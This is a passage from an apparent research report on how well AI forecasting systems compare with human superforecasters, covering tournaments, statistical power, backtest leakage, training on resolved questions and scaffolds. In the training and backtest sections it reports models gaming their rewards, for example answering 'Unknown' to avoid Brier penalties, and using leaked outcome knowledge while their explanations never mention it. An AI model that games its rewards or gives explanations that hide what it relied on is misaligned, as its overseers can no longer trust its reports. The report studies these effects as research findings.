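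The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots get only the last hour and a half of that period and can't see the Pros' forecasts, though they may have slightly fresher news.

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros, so a negative number means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
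|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first year. Metaculus notes that the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout that year. By spring 2026 most of the gap had closed. The probability the bots gave to the actual outcome had gone from typically about 18% lower than the Pros' to about 1% lower.

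The forecasts had also become more alike. Head-to-head scores varied less than half as much from question to question in spring 2026 as they had a year earlier, so the bots had not simply replaced big losses with equally big wins.

The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 27 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones, so this pattern may not last.

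*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result for summer, with the Pros ahead by 0.26 points (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. The summer interval in the table, which is implied by Wilson's p-value, is wider than the spring one, so the true gap could be larger than it was in spring. The change between the two seasons was also far from significant (p = 0.784).

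Individual rankings are more favorable to the humans. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. But the Pros' individual forecasts weren't fully independent, because they could read one another's reasoning before answering. A Pro who adjusted a forecast after reading a colleague's comment had some of the advantage of a team, which no bot had.

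The near tie came from the best few bots. When Wilson combined all 274 of the summer bots, their score fell to −12.08. Someone who picks a forecasting bot at random shouldn't expect a near tie.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, so a bot there competes with hundreds of people of very mixed ability. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third. The contest had only about fifty questions, so luck had a large effect on whether a good forecaster finished third or tenth.

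Metaculus also entered a simpler bot, which ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a standard prompt and a news search. It finished 33rd among 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. However, many people who join the Cup answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place was slightly below the middle. On the same basis, Metaculus's bots had finished 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 in the autumn. A general-purpose model with a simple scaffold was therefore about as good as a typical committed amateur, while Preseen's specialised system was near the top.

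Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, says its system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board for one question. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

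Bots were doing even better in the summer 2026 Cup when de Neufville wrote in August, but the contest was still running. The autumn Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027. De Neufville has a commercial reason to promote AI forecasters, but compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they establish that AI is as good as human forecasters.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and cites ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" well but "beat" much less, because the Pros were still slightly ahead in FutureEval and the superforecasters were slightly ahead overall on ForecastBench in September.

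### Why small gaps are hard to establish

Suppose a new AI system is more accurate than a team of superforecasters by 0.01 on the Brier score, on average, when both answer the same questions. On one question it may score 0.1 better than the humans, and on the next 0.1 worse. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over *n* independent questions has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*.

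To be significant at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. So

0.01 = 2.8 × 0.1/√*n*

which gives √*n* = 28 and *n* ≈ 780. If the true gap is only 0.005, the number of questions quadruples to more than 3,000.

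At the rate Bastani and colleagues measured, a gap of 0.01 represents about eight months of AI progress. But a tournament with a hundred questions would usually fail to distinguish this year's best system from one eight months out of date.

The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about the oil price in successive weeks may provide little more information than one, because a single war could push all ten answers the same way. For this reason, Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot rankings.

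FutureEval uses a different score, but the same calculation applies. The spring interval implies that the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the Pros really are better by 1.25 points, we would need roughly 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, by which time a result about the bots of 2026 would be of little use.

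The difference between 68.9 and 68.8 on ForecastBench is smaller still, about 0.0006 on the Brier score. Establishing it would take around 200,000 questions, even if the humans and the machines had answered the same ones, with the same standard deviation of 0.1.

We may have to expect only small gaps between good forecasters. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* cites a study of American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets beat opinion polls and very simple statistical models by a tiny margin. A match between two strong teams is close to a coin toss, and knowing more about the players helps only a little. If most questions are like that, humans and AI may both be near the limit of possible accuracy, and even a superhuman forecaster would score only slightly better.

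### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. A week after the July announcement, it objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from one exercise in 2024. It also said the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals.

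The institute had conceded part of this in its announcement, warning that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The 2024 market questions may also have been unusual in some way that the difficulty adjustment misses. Dominus looked for such a problem and found a plausible one. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions only moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

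That correction can't account for changes in the markets' accuracy, and the comparison between 2024 and 2026 depends on market prices. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because some traders now use AI, beating them by a given margin is harder today and ForecastBench underrates the current systems; it overrates them if prices have become less accurate. A new round of human forecasts would largely remove this problem.

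Good Judgment doubts that another round like the last would fix much, because the humans would again work without their usual discussion and updating. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but FutureEval already addresses much of it, since its Pros are current, have three days and can talk to one another. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments to support its position, saying the Pros had led "by a large margin", which was true of 2025. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the margin had fallen to 1.25 points in the spring.

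FutureEval doesn't test how well forecasters update their predictions over weeks or months, which Good Judgment considers essential. Good Judgment would like a contest where people and machines continually revise their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. Even then, it might be hard to define what counts as a human forecast. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a superforecaster in 2026 may owe some of her accuracy to the systems she is competing against.

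Another worry is that, with so many AI systems entering ForecastBench, one was bound to get lucky. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that several superforecasters raised this in a survey the institute published in February 2026. The top system on a long leaderboard is probably a little worse than its score suggests. But Cassi's success isn't all luck, since its bot also came sixth of 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament, which used different questions.

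### Are the systems copying the market?

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price, so a system could do quite well by repeating it. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who repeated the displayed price on every market question would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. Dominus calls this score the copier line. Cassi scored 5.7 points above it and the superforecasters 4.7, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below it.

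Dominus then tested 527 entries individually against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction matters because some forecasters with no real advantage will look good by chance. Without it, two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, looked significantly better than the market. Luck alone would produce about two such results if the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market were all only as good as the market.

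This doesn't mean that both were just lucky. People were interested in the superforecasters long before anyone ran the test, so it is reasonable to judge their result (p = 0.017) separately. Dominus also judges Cassi's result (p = 0.004) separately, because the institute had named it three weeks earlier. That is less convincing, because the institute singled Cassi out when it was already leading on many of the same questions.

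The test was also somewhat harder than beating the displayed price, because it compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer and noticeably more accurate. However, systems with web access may have looked up a newer price than the one displayed.

The institute's own experiments show more clearly how much the market price helps. Simple models answering the same market questions typically scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Those models lacked the tools that the competing systems have, so Cassi would presumably lose much less without the price. Still, in January the version of Cassi that checked its answers against the market beat the version that didn't by nearly 0.01 on the Brier score, about twice Cassi's later lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

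The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the contest was fair in this respect. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". But much of the case for funding AI forecasting concerns questions that nobody trades, which have no market price. A system's score when it can see prices probably overstates how well it would do on those questions.

Good Judgment also draws on a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did only as well as the market, and in one explanation it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was slightly below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage in Brier score on that one decision was less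 than 0.02, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

### One system against a crowd's median

A reader of an earlier post by Bastani and colleagues argued that ForecastBench is unfair to AI because it compares one system with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. That median is hard to beat, so a system that matches it should be better than a typical superforecaster. It would be fairer to compare one system with one person, or a crowd of systems with a crowd of people.

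The objection applies less to leading entries such as Cassi's and xAI's, which already combine several forecasts. A person can't easily forecast the same question eight times from scratch, as xAI's system did. The number of models inside a system matters little to a buyer, as long as the price is reasonable.

FutureEval includes both comparisons. In 2026, the bot crowd and the Pro crowd were nearly level. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so combining bots helped a little. In the individual rankings, Pros held the top four places in summer. This fits poorly with the idea that a system that matches the crowd must beat nearly everyone in it, although the Pros discussed the questions, which makes their individual results look stronger than if they had worked alone.

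### Short horizons and convenient questions

All of FutureEval's spring questions covered events due to be settled between January and May 2026. Two typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. ForecastBench also has questions about the more distant future, but it can score them only once they resolve, and its first questions date from 2024.

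Leaving out unresolved questions biases the results as well as reducing the sample. Many long questions, like the one about the Cavendish banana, can resolve Yes early but No only at the end, so the early results contain too many surprises and too few cases in which nothing happened. A forecaster who expects dramatic change could look good for years until the remaining questions resolve.

Good Judgment also objects to the subject matter. It describes two of ForecastBench's market questions as dataset questions in disguise: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is only partly right. A football database can settle the first question after the tournament, but it doesn't show beforehand who will be injured. The July question is a better example, because climate records are a good starting point for a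 forecast.

Good Judgment's broader point is stronger. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which data are scarce, and it says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in that work, though its sample is small. Nobody else can check this because the forecasts are private, and the public tournaments contain few such questions. Alexander also limits his claim of parity to "traditional" questions and explicitly excludes forecasts of AI progress.

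## Backtests, training experiments and builder surveys: what extra effort buys

The tournaments measure how accurate AI forecasters are, but they don't separate the gains from work on forecasting from the gains from general AI progress. Cassi's system has run on models that OpenAI built for general use, and those models would have improved even if nobody had cared about forecasting. The case for a deliberate push depends on how much work on forecasting can add to that general progress.

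Developers can improve AI forecasting by training a model on questions that have already resolved or by building a better scaffold around it. Training has made small models forecast about as well as much larger ones, and good scaffolds have improved forecasts by roughly as much as six months to a year of general progress. However, most of this evidence comes from backtests. Companies are also already paying for both kinds of work.

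### How resolved questions become a training signal

A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so its developers can ask it to forecast later events whose outcomes they already know. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a model called OpenForecaster.

1. They collected about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025, using an archive that stores each month's news as it stood at the time.
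2. A language model wrote up to three questions from each article, with rules for resolving them and the answers. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. (Yulia Svyrydenko did.)
3. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best remaining one for each article and removed hints. More than 40% of the chosen questions had the answer somewhere in their own text. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 survived.
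4. The model in training answered each question several times. It saw at most five extracts from news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved.
5. Another model checked the answers against the outcome, and the training algorithm made the reasoning that had scored well more likely in future.

A yes-or-no question can illustrate the last step. Suppose a model forecasts four times whether a bill will pass and answers 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The bill passes, so the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.235. The algorithm compares each score with that average. It makes the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% answers more likely and the reasoning behind the 30% and 50% answers less likely, with the biggest adjustments for the 30% and 80% answers.

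The algorithm rewards results, however good or bad the reasoning. If the bill really had an 80% chance, it would still fail one time in five, and then the algorithm would favour the 30% attempt. It favours the better forecasts only on average, over thousands of questions. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, considers whether a task with this much chance in it belongs with mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answers. Chandak and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for names and places, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, because bad reasoning often gets a yes-or-no question right but seldom gets these right.

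The choice of reward also matters. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became overconfident. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, since a correct guess made with low confidence received almost no reward. Combining the two rewards cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

The usual version of the algorithm rescales the differences on each question so that they have the same spread, which means a disastrous forecast is penalized little more than a slightly bad one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Without the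 rescaling, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched from English to Chinese in mid-sentence, and the team had to add penalties for both.

### What training gained

The first two of the table's three experiments use the Brier score, where lower is better. The third uses Metaculus's baseline score, where higher is better. Always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

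| Model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Larger or leading general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, 14 billion parameters | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |
| Foresight-32B, 32 billion parameters | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion parameters | Metaculus's bot tournament, April–June 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro: slightly below 45.8 |

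Turtel and colleagues trained the model in the first row on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 100,000 generated ones. Its score of 0.190 comes from averaging seven forecasts per question. A single forecast from a model trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199, so the extra data and the averaging together account for over a third of the gain. The market price scored 0.151, far better than any of the models. The training ran on one computer with eight graphics chips, which is very little by the standards of AI companies.

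Foresight-32B improved most, but it also had the most room to improve, since its starting score of 0.247 is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained it on 5,120 questions generated from news, with forecast dates up to January 2025, and tested it on forecasts made from February onwards. Its average calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Applying a simple formula to the untrained model's forecasts might have achieved part of that reduction. The paper doesn't test this, though it does compare training with taking the median of seven forecasts, which lowered the score only to 0.239.

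The third model started from a stronger position. Mantic, a forecasting start-up, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a given date, as described in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Training raised the model's baseline score, which is logarithmic, from 38.6 to 45.8. This means that the probability it typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%. The model went from below all the leading general models to marginally above them. Its errors also differed from theirs, so it received 40% of the weight in the best combination of models that Mantic could find.

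OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets it hadn't seen in training, it earned a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size but wasn't trained for forecasting. It named the right answer less often than some of the larger models. Training also improved its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but a few of the larger models still did better.

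None of these experiments trained a model to do its own research. Mantic's search agents gathered the evidence, and training changed only the model that turned it into a probability. Training added 7 points with that research and Mantic's forecasting tools but 3 without them, so better training and better scaffolds may each make the other more useful. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an attempt to train the search as well, using a stream of live questions. Live questions would avoid leakage, but the model could learn only as fast as they resolve.

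Live tests of trained models are fewer and less impressive. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight 32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* reports that Foresight-32B beat models including o3 and Grok 4 on 251 questions, all forecast on 25 July 2025. Lightning Rod built the model and ran the test itself. In ForecastBench's November 2025 round, the model scored 69.3 on the Brier Index. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculates that a formula using only market prices and the past frequency of similar events would have scored 70.8. The difference could be luck, but that round gives no sign that the trained model could beat the formula.

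*Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* (2026) describes a hobbyist's test of a bot that used OpenAI's o4-mini with extra training on forecasting. The bot competed against simpler bots in a four-week Metaculus contest. It scored higher on numeric questions, with 14.6 points against 9.3, but lower on yes-or-no questions and overall. Its builder has only low to medium confidence in the results because there were so few questions.

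### What a backtest can hide

All three results in the table come from backtests, and information about the outcome can get into a backtest in ways a careful developer might miss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. You should say yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the traveller couldn't yet know the answer.

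Real test sets contain the same flaw. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer used the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved by 2025, the answer had to be No. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and 10% in another could be deduced this way. Questions written from later news can reveal even more. One was whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened.

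Web searches also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even when the pages are old, their ranking can reflect later events. A search for Wuhan limited to the years before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then.

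*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined 38,879 pages that Google returned for 393 resolved questions with its date filter on, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. It describes the leakage as "pervasive, not incidental". Removing the pages with leaks doesn't fully restore the original conditions. An article that someone later corrected may at first have pointed to the wrong outcome and misled forecasters, but if a filter removes it, the system in the backtest won't retrieve it.

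Asking a model about events it already knows, and telling it to ignore everything after a certain date, seems like an easier alternative but only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on events it knows about and 0.20 on events it can't know about. If the instruction worked fully, it would raise the first score to 0.20. On average, it closed 48% of the gap, which in this example would raise the score only to about 0.15.

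To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had probably seen the answers, but GPT-5.1 had not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a model can apparently use leaked knowledge without mentioning it. Models trained to reason at length benefited more from leaked knowledge than the others did, yet 98.8% of their explanations made no reference to anything after the cutoff date.

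Leaked answers in training data can make a model worse at forecasting, as well as inflate its scores. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaked answers, its forecasting got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved forecasting once they removed the leaks.

Mantic's result may have a subtler problem. Its test questions came from a tournament held from April to June 2025, but its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. The model hadn't seen the test questions, but it could have learned from later training questions how the world looked in late 2025, which no forecaster knew that spring. To avoid this, Paleka and colleagues recommend putting all training events before all test events. Mantic reports no check for the problem in its post, so some of the 7 points may not reflect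 forecasting skill.

Even a backtest without leaks can favour the wrong system. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had about an even chance of scoring very well on all of them, and better than a forecaster who allowed for both results. A developer who tries twenty scaffolds on one period and keeps the best may be selecting for that kind of luck.

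### Two scaffolds in detail

The hedge fund Bridgewater has the best-documented claim to have brought AI up to the level of superforecasters with a scaffold, the AIA Forecaster. On 498 old ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Without search, the system scored 0.123. Letting it plan its own searches brought the score to 0.114, and adding a supervising model to look into disagreements between ten separate forecasts brought it to 0.1125. The remaining improvement came from a formula that makes forecasts more extreme, for example turning 70% into about 81%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

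To check for leakage, Bridgewater had a language model review the search results and checked a sample of 502 by hand. The model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the sample, and Bridgewater estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained one. At that rate, a system that reads 50 results for a question has a 56% chance of seeing at least one leak, though the real figure may well be lower because leaks probably cluster on certain questions. Bridgewater also recalculated the score as if the system had answered 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, which made the score worse by only 0.0007.

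That is reassuring about obvious leaks, but the check couldn't detect whether later events had influenced the search rankings. Even without leaks, a lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters is too small to mean much on 498 questions.

The system also did worse on a harder test. Bridgewater asked for forecasts at five dates in each of 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, for a total of 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, OpenAI's o3 without the scaffold scored 0.132, and the market price scored 0.111. A mixture of about two thirds market price and one third AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, so the system added information that the market price lacked.

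Its live test, in August 2025, covered only 64 markets. The system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but Bridgewater acknowledges that the sample is too small to distinguish the two. The effect of search was much clearer, since without it the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), updates a summary after each search with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the model began at 50%, fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, and rose to 65% when it found that Trump had signed an order and Google Maps had complied. It then found that WorldAtlas used fixed images that someone would have to redraw, and it answered 28%. The other four runs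 missed this. The average was 57%, and the name didn't appear.

Murphy reports a Brier Index of 73.3 for BLF and 70.8 for Cassi on the same 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025. The comparison isn't fair, because Cassi made its forecasts live, while Murphy ran BLF afterwards on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. An audit also flagged information from after the forecast date in about 1.5% of the search results BLF kept. Murphy says the backtest doesn't establish how BLF would do on live questions.

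Murphy's comparison of each model with and without the running summary is a better guide to the scaffold's value, because both versions had the same search tools and the same opportunities for leakage. The summary added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, it subtracted 0.4 points, which could be chance.

Some of Bridgewater's improvements didn't carry over either. In Murphy's preliminary tests, having a model combine the separate forecasts, as Bridgewater did, worked less well than taking a plain average. Recalibrating the forecasts brought no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it was the final step that took Bridgewater's system past the superforecasters. The two systems differ in other ways, but the results fit Finnveden's warning that new models may make today's scaffolding obsolete, so funders can't assume that a technique that helped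 one model will help the next.

### How many months a scaffold is worth

After its autumn 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 builders and matched their answers with their bots' results. The five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than plain versions of the same models. Peer scores, the measure used here, compare a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Leading models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so 5 points equalled five or six months of model improvement and 11 points about a year.

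Metaculus' *FutureEval* puts the gain at roughly nine months, but "only on top of the right model". Better prompts couldn't bring a weaker model up to the level of the leading ones. The figure is somewhat high because the top five bots were partly lucky, and a typical builder's scaffold would have gained less.

More work didn't reliably produce a better bot. The hours builders reported were almost unrelated to their scores (r = 0.08). Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. Still, everyone who reported more than 80 hours won some prize money, and most non-winners had spent very little time. This suggests that a modest amount of work helps a lot and further work often adds little.

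Winners typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for non-winners, and drew on more sources of research. These differences may not explain why they won. Only ten non-winners responded and the survey covered many features, so some of the differences could be due to chance. A builder who pays for 28 calls is also probably more careful in other ways.

Scaffolds seem to have become more important as builders have settled on the same models. In spring 2025, Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold, because its own simple bot came second of 96. Its best simple bot came 14th that autumn and, according to Metaculus, 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The larger field explains only part of the fall. Metaculus repeated its survey that spring, and *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* analyses the answers of 48 builders. The ten most successful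 respondents all used GPT-5.2 or later, so by then choosing a strong model gave the top builders little advantage over one another.

In November 2026, Alexander put general models about six months behind specialised systems and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. He gives no calculation, and in July several people in the field had told him that nine months was too low, so the change from nine months to six may not mean that the lead shrank.

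FutureSearch's backtests compare its own system with general models more directly. In April 2026, it reported a Brier score of 0.119 for its system on 1,417 questions, against 0.130 for the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a new set of 2,386 questions that summer, its system scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120. The lead had fallen by more than half, although the questions were different and the summer score also covers numeric forecasts.

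Moving from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.132 on the same summer questions, to Opus 5 improved the score by about 0.012, roughly three times FutureSearch's remaining lead. Opus 5's more recent training cutoff may have helped. FutureSearch found no sign that Opus 5 had been trained on the outcomes, since it couldn't name the winners of the Kentucky Derby or the Eurovision Song Contest in May 2026, just before most of the questions began. FutureSearch also gave the general models its own research tools and stored web pages, so its lead might be larger over a chatbot without them.

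### Who already pays for accuracy

Cassi, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen have already built systems with leads of about six or nine months. A donor who paid for another system would bring forecasting forward only by the time by which it beat theirs, which could easily be nothing.

Companies have an obvious commercial incentive to improve AI forecasting. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Companies have reason to publicise their best results, and neither claim is much evidence of accuracy on a question like whether two countries will sign a treaty. But investors can fund this work without believing every such claim. Bridgewater paid for the AIA Forecaster, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench.

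A forecaster can look profitable even if it is less accurate than the market overall. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on each of their 1,265 Polymarket questions, buying Yes when their model's probability was above the market price and No when it was below. They estimated a profit of $52, a return of more than 10%, although the market's Brier score was much better than the model's. Real trading would be harder, since large bets move the price. Preseen's founder said that the easy money on Kalshi was limited and that similar AIs were now competing for it.

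This competition pushes companies to become more accurate, but it also gives them a reason to keep their methods secret. So far, they have still published a surprising amount. Bridgewater described its system in detail, Lightning Rod released Foresight-32B and its training data, and FutureSearch made its latest set of questions public. These cases are evidence against the claim that the market won't provide open research on forecasting. The releases may be advertising by young companies that would stop publishing if their methods became more valuable, but that is a guess.

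Outsiders mostly can't give the strongest models extra training, because their owners don't release them. Mantic trained an open model, but only to the level of Gemini 3 Pro. Google could apply similar training to Gemini itself, and nobody outside the company knows how much that would improve its forecasts. If the gain is large, persuading one AI company to try it might achieve more than funding several start-ups.

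### What companies may leave undone

The case for charitable funding is strongest for independent tests. A company that publishes its own benchmark chooses the questions and has an interest in the result. FutureSearch's system ranks first on its own benchmark, but it was 19th on ForecastBench and second in Metaculus's summer bot tournament. These differences don't imply cheating, since the tests measure different things, but a buyer would want to see all three results. Independent tests can be expensive, particularly when they involve paying superforecasters to answer new questions, and companies would plausibly underfund them. No experiment has tested whether more independent tests would make AI forecasters improve faster.

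Companies may also neglect questions that matter to the public but not to traders. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans heavily towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and that about half of an early set of ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflict. Developers who tune their systems on such questions could make them weaker elsewhere. But a system that forecasts share prices will also answer questions about public health, and no study has yet shown that those answers are less accurate.

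There is somewhat better evidence for strictly dated training data. OpenForecaster's training method kept producing better results as Chandak and colleagues added questions, at least for small models. They couldn't use Reuters or the Associated Press, which block the archive they relied on, so a donor might help just by paying for licences. Training models only on decades-old material would also require dated text, but that project would be slower and more expensive.

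Web pages change, so if nobody stores copies this year, developers in 2028 won't be able to recover what a forecaster could have read. Companies keep such copies, and FutureSearch used about 15 million stored documents for one of its benchmarks. But each company chooses what to save and whom to share it with. A public archive would partly duplicate theirs, and nobody has measured how much sooner it would lead to a better forecaster. Any fixed set of questions also becomes less useful as new models learn the answers in their ordinary training, so a donor would have to keep paying for new material.

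## Experiments with question formats: conditional, causal and open-ended questions

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen by a certain date. People who make decisions about AI usually want to know other things, such as what would happen if they passed a law. Critics often object that forecasting handles only narrow questions, and so far they are partly right. AI forecasters will answer questions about a law's effects, and in experiments they tend to get the direction of an effect right. But they are much worse at judging its size, and there are still no good public tests of them on real policies.

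### From a policy question to a proxy

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to make AI companies let outside inspectors test new models before release. A forecaster could estimate whether inspections would make a serious AI accident less likely, but can't settle the whole decision, because it depends partly on how much economic growth the minister would give up for safety. Whether inspections would make an accident less likely is a causal question. No event can show that the forecaster's answer was right, because the country will either have inspections or not, and nobody will see both outcomes.

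The closest question that can be resolved is a conditional one: if parliament passes the law by the end of 2027, will an AI system cause an accident costing more than $1 billion by the end of 2030? But accidents that large are too rare to use for scoring the forecasts.

So the question writer looks for something that happens more often and settles on a count. If the law passes, how many AI incidents will a public database list for 2028? Anyone can score this question, but it leaves out most of what the minister wanted to know. The database mixes trivial incidents with serious ones. The count also depends on how hard people look, and a law that sends inspectors into AI companies would probably uncover more incidents. A forecast that the count will be 30% higher with the law could be accurate and still lead the minister to reject a law that would have made people safer.

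### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Replacing a causal question with a conditional one can mislead people about elections, just as it can about interest-rate cuts and recessions. In an example from Alexander, voters want to know whether a party would harm the economy, but the party may win because the economy is already doing badly.

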